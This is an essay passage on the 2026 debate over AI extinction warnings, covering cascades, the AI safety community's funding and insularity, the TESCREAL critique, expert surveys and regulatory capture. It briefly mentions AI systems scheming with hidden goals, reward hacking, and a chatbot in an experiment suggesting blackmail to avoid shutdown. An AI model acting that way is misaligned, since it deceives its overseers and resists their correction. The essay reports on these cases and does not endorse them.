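Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind. The more they hear about it, the more likely it seems and the more they talk about it, so other people hear about it more too. A claim can then seem more plausible without anyone having learned anything new. This happens with true claims as well as false ones, so neither 169 million views nor spreading through a cascade, if that happened, would be evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

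An information cascade can produce the same result even when people reason carefully. Each person sensibly gives some weight to earlier endorsements of a warning, so a large crowd may endorse it on the evidence of only the first few people.

Parts of the September story look like this. Almost every article reported the latest view count, which became news in itself. Politicians reacted to the thread, reporters covered the politicians, and television covered the argument. An automated monitor of harm from AI, run by the international economic organisation OECD, logged the resignation itself in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Someone who counted the monitor's entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would be counting this warning as a harmful event.

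The cascade explanation fits other parts less well. Someone who learns for the first time that the people building a technology think it might kill everyone has good reason to worry more. It is a cascade only if that person's worry keeps growing when they hear the same claim for the tenth time. Distinguishing the two would require questioning the same people repeatedly during those weeks, because counts of views or articles do not show how each person's worry changes.

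The idea of a cascade is most helpful in explaining why Coxon's warning was the one that spread. Lichtenberg notes that cascades often begin for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first or when a platform's software promotes it. Once the public was ready, many other warnings might have had the same effect as Coxon's. If so, there may be no interesting reason why people heard him and not Adler.

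### Into November

The argument was still going two weeks after the resignation, when national leaders published their call for control of frontier AI on the same day that Trump reassured people about robots. The Paris Call and the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic followed in November. The statement repeated Coxon's charge about racing.

The subject stayed on the agenda of governments and campaigners for at least ten weeks, far longer than most viral posts last. Whether the wider public stayed interested is uncertain, because the content analyses of AI news end in 2024 and X's total is cumulative, so it cannot show a decline. The prospect of a slowdown pushed share prices down on the morning of 14 September, but two months later the company Coxon had left held its record share sale, so investors had either stopped worrying or never been worried.

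## Who belongs to the AI safety community and how it works

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time for organisations concerned with AI safety, roughly a fifth as many as Anthropic alone employed a year later. Journalists who cover AI risk often quote people from this small group, many of whom live in the same few cities, read the same forums and depend on the same donors.

### How many people, and who pays them

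A member of the AI safety community searched for safety organisations and estimated from their websites that about 1,100 people worked at them. About 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the same person's estimates for 2022. A more thorough search may explain some of that growth, but the number of technical staff also grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025.

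Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley said it had about 18 full-time technical staff, not 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The list has few Chinese organisations and includes Apart Research twice. It also leaves out university researchers who study AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation, so the true total is probably higher. The list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which people usually place in the AI ethics community, so the boundary of the AI safety community is also unclear.

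For years most of the AI safety community's money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Its yearly spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found CSET, the Georgetown centre whose researchers later counted killer-robot articles. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

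The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, became a second big donor in 2022 and gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in about six months. The fund ended when his exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give the money back.

Governments have since become major funders. By mid-2026, public bodies in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia had committed about $310 million. The largest employer in the 2025 count was also a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, with 75 people. A few rich donors therefore no longer pay for the whole field, though they paid for most of it while researchers were deciding what to study.

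### From forum reader to researcher

Many members came to the field through reading, and some of today's best-known safety researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter story. Newcomers can discuss these ideas on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, and get career advice from 80,000 Hours, an organisation linked to effective altruism. They can then apply to a training programme such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

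People in the AI safety community move between labs, charities and government. METR, which tests the most capable models, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that charities in this community spend $10 million a year placing fellows in the US Congress.

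Paul Christiano has worked in several parts of the AI safety community. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and became head of safety at the US government's AI testing body. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

These ties matter when journalists need an independent expert. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face as outsiders, and neither sells a model that competes with OpenAI's. But Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and both groups exist because their founders expected AI to become dangerous. So although they are commercially independent of OpenAI, they are not independent of the community that had predicted such incidents. Their report therefore deserves the same checking as any other, and it describes what the agents did in enough detail to make that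 possible.

### The study of an "epistemic culture"

The best-known outside study of the community is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues published in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what it knows, including which questions it asks, what it accepts as evidence and whom it trusts.

Ahmed and her colleagues also call the group an "epistemic community". Political scientists usually reserve that term for professionals with recognised expertise and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" (definition quoted in *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Ahmed's team uses it for any group with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge, so readers can't infer from the label whether the group's expertise is sound.

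The study opens with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing, joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk, and ends up at a technology company building language models. The researchers then examine four places where the community recruits people and produces ideas:

- **Forums and career advice.** People who find an argument convincing online can get help finding a job working on it.
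- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end badly. An early date gives others a reason to change careers.
- **Safety research.** Papers turn a broad fear into problems that a newcomer can work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, set out five, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.
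- **Prize competitions.** A donor offers money for good answers to a question, which attracts outsiders and tells them which questions the community thinks important.

The study's main conclusion is that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other. Recruits write forecasts and papers that persuade donors and attract more recruits. If an early assumption is wrong, much work may depend on it before anyone outside the group examines it.

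Ahmed gave Hendrix some examples from her research. The FTX fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and some of them saw this as just another grant, without asking what ideas were behind it. She had met people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. She had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. The posts are the most troubling example, because hiding these links makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether two endorsements are independent. But Ahmed did not say how common such advice is.

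Much of the pattern would fit any young science. Climate researchers also recruit students, make forecasts and win prizes, and this doesn't make their findings worse. AI safety differs in how few donors it had and how little of its central claim anyone could test when it was growing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed's findings by proposing a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that people who don't know or trust them could check the work.

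The study itself came from a fairly close-knit group. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. Co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she gathered papers about power that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Critics of AI safety complain about this sort of arrangement, though it doesn't make Ahmed's findings wrong.

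### Disagreement on the inside

People inside the community agree less than its open letters suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what they expected to happen and what the field should do.

Seven of them at least partly accepted the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing influence. Seven thought the first AI to match people at nearly all mental work would resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

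McLean also asked about the community's mistakes, and the answers were much the same as outsiders' complaints. They included relying too much on theory, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views and helping the leading AI companies. Some also thought that calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake.

McLean chose his interviewees partly for the diversity of their opinions, so a range of views was to be expected. Everyone he asked already took extinction from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was available. The interviewees shared the basic worry but disagreed about how disaster would happen and how to prevent it. McLean acknowledges that his interviews can't show how many people in the field hold each view.

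### Cut off from the universities

Most academics long regarded AI safety as "very fringe", the Montreal professor David Krueger told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. The community responded by setting up its own training programmes, funding and places to publish. Computer science students now want to work on safety, but much of the field still operates outside universities.

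The community has practical reasons for this. Training a leading model takes more computing power than any university can afford, and peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing in computer science has also become so unreliable that one major conference condemned reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

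Other reasons for not publishing in ordinary venues are harder to defend. In 2023 Krueger listed those he had heard from safety researchers outside academia, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective site related to LessWrong, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally on the subject isn't enough.

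The community's insularity can also distort its research. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the tastes of donors and Anthropic's leaders.

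The most serious example concerns scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to obey. A group of scientists quoted by Transformer compared research on scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers wanted so much to find apes talking that they over-interpreted what the animals did. The scientists pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that superintelligence might be near. The scientists take the risk seriously and want more careful experiments. The 2026 break-ins don't remove the problem of over-interpretation, because someone still has to interpret why the models acted as they did.

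Frazier (2024) disputes that the community is insular, arguing in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that it includes people from many countries and professions, some of whom build AI for a living and would lose money from strict rules. But he also counts people who share some of the community's doubts without calling themselves members, and a definition that broad is bound to produce a diverse group. The people who write the forecasts and receive the grants are much more uniform.

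The isolation also hurts the community politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the community warned about AI risk before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. A reader responding to Transformer's article on insularity thought researchers had got used to talking to one another, and so gave the public technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives, whereas climate scientists had learned to tell human stories.

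### Warning about AI while building it

Many of the people who warn about AI also help make it more capable. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The week he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Semafor reported.

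Outsiders are understandably baffled that people who worry about powerful AI help to build it. Members usually answer that somebody will build it whatever they do, so it is better to have careful people at the forefront, where they can study the latest models and influence decisions. This is partly true for safety researchers, but every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and as a result they all move faster than they say they would like.

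The community's safety work has been hard to keep separate from AI progress. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, most of what it spent on technical safety that year. Later in 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and others published a method for training AI with human preferences. People compare pairs of a system's attempts, a second program learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the system is then trained to produce what that program rates highly. The aim was to give machines goals that nobody could write down, which is the problem central to Russell's argument. The method also worked very well for making chatbots pleasant to use, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The number of papers about it grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

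Members of the AI safety community who describe themselves as steering the future have some justification, though they have not always steered it where they intended. One of McLean's interview questions reflects this ambition. He asked the experts to imagine a world in which AI would have destroyed humanity without the community, and to explain how the community had prevented it. A few objected that people in the field already spend too much time on such theories.

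Critics tend to accept that the community has great influence but object to how that influence is used. Ahmed thinks the community has been extraordinarily effective with the media and policymakers. Frazier was less impressed in 2024, noting that the letter calling for a pause had done nothing to slow AI. Both can be right, since heads of government have taken up the community's warnings while AI companies have kept training larger models.

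### The TESCREAL critique

The most hostile account of the community comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the present harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement they criticise. Their 2024 paper appeared in the same special issue as Ahmed's. They and their supporters make an argument with five parts, some much stronger than others.

1. **Seven movements form one bundle.** TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (its libertarian branch), singularitarianism (the hope for machines that surpass people), cosmism (the dream of spreading through space), Rationalism (the LessWrong kind), effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The same people do recur in several of them. But many effective altruists mainly want to buy malaria nets, and Torres told Hendrix that many employees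 of AI companies reject these ideas or have never heard of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, count the notion that all safety researchers are committed longtermists among the oversimplified stories that each side tells about the other.

2. **The bundle continues eugenics.** *Whose Safety?* (2026), which accepts the argument, describes it as linking the community to a second wave of the eugenics tradition. Both aim at a better kind of human being, and LessWrong has hosted posts on what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics". Transhumanists reply that they want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists sterilised people by force. The charge also has little to do with what most safety researchers work on, since the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected are mainly about limiting the risks of capable AI systems.

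3. **These ideas started the race to build general-purpose AI.** Torres says that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation, and that the founders of DeepMind acted on a belief that superintelligence would be the turning point of history. The founders' own accounts support much of this. The further claim, that without these ideologies almost nobody would be discussing such AI, is doubtful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of machines coming to dominate people, long before Extropianism or effective altruism existed. Whatever started the race, billions of dollars now keep it going.

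4. **"Existential risk" doesn't mean what the public thinks.** In this literature it includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, and "humanity" can include engineered descendants who replace us. On that definition, Torres argues, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe. This is a fair warning about some of Bostrom's writing. It matters less for the warnings of 2026, in which Hubinger and Coxon wrote about AI killing everyone, and nobody needs a theory of posthuman life to object to that.

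5. **A few people are choosing everyone's future.** Torres calls the vision a kind of tyranny, drawn up almost entirely by white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, with hardly a thought for Islamic, indigenous, feminist or disabled people's ideas of a good future. *Whose Safety?* makes a related and more concrete complaint, that the companies wrote their own safety rules without democratic deliberation.

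The last part is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's hidden beliefs. People can object to a handful of companies deciding how much risk everyone else must bear, whether the founders want to upload their minds or only to sell software. Some members of the community agree, so they ask for treaties and regulation.

The critics' proposed remedy is also close to Yudkowsky's. Burrell told Hendrix that engineers should build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, and stop trying to replace human intelligence. Yudkowsky also wants to stop the attempt to build superintelligence. Torres answers that even the gloomiest members of the community want superintelligence eventually, and only think that people aren't ready for it.

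### Do AI researchers agree with the community?

Most AI researchers don't belong to the AI safety community. In surveys, many share its worry, but at lower odds.

The newest survey is about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this because they worry about extinction, job losses or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many accept the loss-of-control argument.

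In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The experts thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because "catastrophe" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. The experts' list of the most severe harms included dangerous capabilities, weapons, concentrated power and false information.

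The best large survey on extinction risk is still one from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. One group of 1,321 was asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

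Katja Grace, who leads the survey, belongs to the community whose views she is testing. She is the Berkeley researcher whose dinner parties Marantz described. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's links with effective altruism and the framing of its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, answers several such objections. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

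These checks make it unlikely that worried activists produced the result, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. A rival 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached about 50% more people, but only 4% of those contacted responded, according to AI Impacts.

People are also bad at expressing small chances. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds, as one chance in some number, the median was 750,000 times lower. Nobody knows whether AI researchers' answers would change as much, but "5%" may sometimes mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

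Even with these doubts, the gap between AI researchers and the leaders of the AI safety community is large. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leading figures in the field let the organisers publish their answers to a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used another version of the question to survey the audience at a Harvard event on the subject.

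| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Leading figures in AI safety, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| The audience at Harvard, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The questions were not identical, and AI improved a great deal between the first survey and the other two, so the researchers might give higher numbers today. The Harvard row shows that people who choose to attend an event about extinction can be far gloomier than AI researchers, and even gloomier than the professionals who worry most about AI.

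Members of the community sometimes say that other AI researchers are less worried because they haven't studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had come across few of the field's basic concepts, which gives this explanation some support. A sceptic could reply that those concepts circulate mostly among people who were already worried. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing the two groups' knowledge won't settle which is right.

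AI researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. In 2014 Bostrom cited a survey whose median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. In the first AI Impacts survey, two years later, the median forecast for machines that outperform people was 2061. By 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The surveys asked different questions, but a 13-year change in one year shows that researchers don't have a settled view for anyone to represent.

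People outside the AI safety community also expect fast progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The experts' median answer was 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

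### The split with AI ethics

Journalists also call the AI ethics community for critical comment, and it has often competed with the AI safety community for attention and funding. The two groups disagree first about what "safety" means. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a matter of safety, with a California bill two years later that was mostly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet one of these standards without meeting the other. At the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked whether, when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, that isn't "existential for her".

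In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. That definition would include most work on bias and surveillance. But they point out that people and organisations in the field often don't talk as if they accepted it.

The two groups also work apart. *Mind the Gap!*, a network study of more than 6,000 papers, found that researchers mostly write with others from their own side and that there are few connections between the sides. Much of this contact could disappear if a handful of people stopped working across the divide.

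Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety research by comparing 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered the safety papers largely from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harm that had already happened, while safety researchers wrote more about preventing harm that capable systems might cause. Both groups worried about secretive companies, results that can't be reproduced and weak regulation. The comparison may miss some of the sharper differences because it used only titles and abstracts and left out blog posts, where much safety research first appears.

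Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the groups deal with each other. Some people attack the other side's motives, some ignore the other side, and some attend the same conference without addressing each other's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth, critical bridging, in which the groups state openly where they disagree and work together on shared problems. For instance, a test of whether a model behaves as its maker promises is useful both to someone worried about biased hiring and to someone worried about extinction.

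*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics to include more work on governance and on how AI systems fail within organisations. Political alliances may be easier than this broadening because they don't require either side to adopt the other's view of the future. For example, Torres and Nate Soares both signed November's statement against Anthropic.

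## Whether the warnings serve those who give them

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction benefits the people who spread it by advertising the power of AI, inviting rules that shut out smaller rivals, or attracting money from rich donors.

These charges are hard to combine. If talk of extinction is good advertising, it should make people want AI. But Trump's adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story. Both charges might hold for different audiences, since the same warning could excite investors and put off customers.

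### Talk of extinction as advertising

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real, but he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Companies that hope for trillion-dollar share sales have to convince investors that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and he asks what could be more powerful than something that might cause extinction.

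In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball puts more of the blame on the companies. He argues that they have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they present the danger as a result of these men's genius. He adds that the companies now seem to believe the myth.

The journalist Karl Bode (2026) is harsher, writing in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate" and that this helped companies overstate what their software can do. He also says that Coxon's main concern is that software has "gone sentient". That is a poor description of the warning, since the lines that made Coxon famous are about hacking and a race to superintelligence, not consciousness.

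The warnings did not start as marketing, because they began long before companies had anything to sell. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which is hostile to the warnings, dates Yudkowsky's institute to 2000, 22 years before ChatGPT (though he first meant it to hasten superintelligence). Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies, which don't fit his article's subheading that extinction is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Companies may still have adopted the story because it was useful.

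The marketing charge also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who had no AI to sell or who left companies that did. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Jeffrey Ladish quit Anthropic in 2022 and later started Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. Warnings can still bring such people fame, donations or book sales, but not chatbot customers.

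Serazio's own research raises another difficulty. In more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. Advertisers seem to think customers want something helpful and harmless, so investors are the more likely audience for talk of extinction.

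There is little evidence on whether the warnings attract investors. The fall in share prices on 14 September 2026 suggests that investors disliked the prospect of a slowdown, and Anthropic's record share sale two months later shows that the warnings did not deter them. Neither event shows that anyone invested because of a warning, and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue is a simpler explanation for the sale. An economist could test whether warnings attract investors by comparing the value of AI companies just before and after many of them, separating predictions of extinction from calls for a slowdown. A similar comparison of new subscriptions would show whether customers respond.

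If the warnings are a publicity campaign, it has gone badly with the public and politicians. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems whose makers say they will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". But advertising sometimes backfires, so the warnings could still have been intended as publicity.

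There is better evidence that fear attracts readers and viewers. Freethink reports that a Guardian writer's piece on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as his piece on the best cases. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it came out. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told the gathering in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. People chose to mention these successes, so the examples don't show how often fear works. But they do give journalists and video makers a motive to favour frightening stories, whatever the companies want.

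### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over their regulators that the rules serve the companies. In December 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block a model's training or release. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

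Commentators on both the left and the right suspect that AI companies' warnings serve the companies themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, a column in the left-leaning New Republic, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued in the conservative Washington Examiner that Anthropic needs the protection of an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Political Wire (2026), in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*, quoted VandeHei and Allen at length and then wondered whether the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

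VandeHei and Allen were more inclined to believe the companies, because most businesses have fought limits on competition "since the dawn of capitalism". This is too generous, since established companies have often welcomed rules that newcomers struggle to meet. In 2023 the AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico, in remarks that The New American reprinted, that only some companies could cope with a licensing system for AI, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

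Amodei's plan could both help and hurt the leading AI companies. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs Anthropic, so requiring audits of small companies would protect the big ones. But the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the companies with the most advanced models and give everyone else time to catch up, so a company that only wanted to shut out rivals would have little reason to propose it. Which effect was stronger would depend largely on how large or capable a model had to be before the rules applied.

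In September, Sacks made a different argument, that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." His challenge is reasonable, particularly for Anthropic, which had dropped its own commitments to pause unilaterally in February. The usual reply, which the employees gave in "Pacing the Frontier", is that nobody wants to slow down alone while rivals carry on. That reply became a little weaker on 12 September, when the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But the endorsements aren't binding, and competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

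### What the companies paid for

Political spending is a harder test than public statements. Two networks of super PACs, American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 elections. The table draws on Fortune (2025), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

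| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025, with about $100 million | Some months later, to counter Leading the Future |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's head Dario Amodei ($1 million) and others |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
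| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. As a state legislator, he had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him slightly lower, at $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

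Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, which suggests that the whole industry isn't using fear to obtain regulation. If it were, its money should have gone to people like him. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. OpenAI's leaders can't easily claim to have been consistent, because they called for limits on AI at the end of the year although the company's president had been among the biggest donors to the campaign against state rules. However, he and his wife gave their own money, and a person can want national rules while opposing state ones.

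The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better, because it has asked for stronger rules and also paid for the campaign to get them. Besides Amodei's $1 million, the company gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. But a company that believed its own warnings would do the same, so the spending can't show which motive it had. AI companies would also benefit from a weak national law that overrode strict state laws, and they would not need to warn of extinction to get one.

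Neither side achieved much with its spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Bode expects many "protectionist new AI laws" in 2027, a prediction readers will be able to check. If he is right, those laws will burden small developers more than large ones, and the largest companies will have lobbied for the provisions that cause this.

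### Profitable beliefs

People can profit from a belief they hold sincerely. A locksmith who warns about burglars may sell more locks, but he may also have seen many break-ins. We can tell whether someone is sincere by checking whether they keep the belief when it is no longer profitable.

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, both invested early in Anthropic and also pay for work on AI risk. They therefore stand to gain if fear of careless AI companies drives customers or regulators towards Anthropic. But Tallinn helped to found the Cambridge centre on extinction risk in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have adopted the belief that AI is dangerous to promote his investment. Anthropic answers the suspicion of self-interest by saying that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including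 itself.

The investment may still influence which solutions people propose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Post that AI safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help the labs. But he saw "a real risk" that many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to suggest measures that would hurt them. This concern seems more plausible than the idea that rich men made up the danger.

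Selection could also make profitable beliefs common without anyone lying. People who think AI is too dangerous to build do not start AI companies, but someone who thinks it is dangerous and that careful people should build it first may start one, attract worried and talented staff, and become rich. The heads of the successful companies would then mostly be sincere and hold the view that suited their business. Neither their sincerity nor their wealth would be good evidence of whether that view is right.

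People who dismiss the warnings can also benefit from their position, though they too may believe what they say. Andreessen invests in AI and has paid to keep regulation light, and Sacks launched an AI super PAC in 2026.

### Paying for journalism

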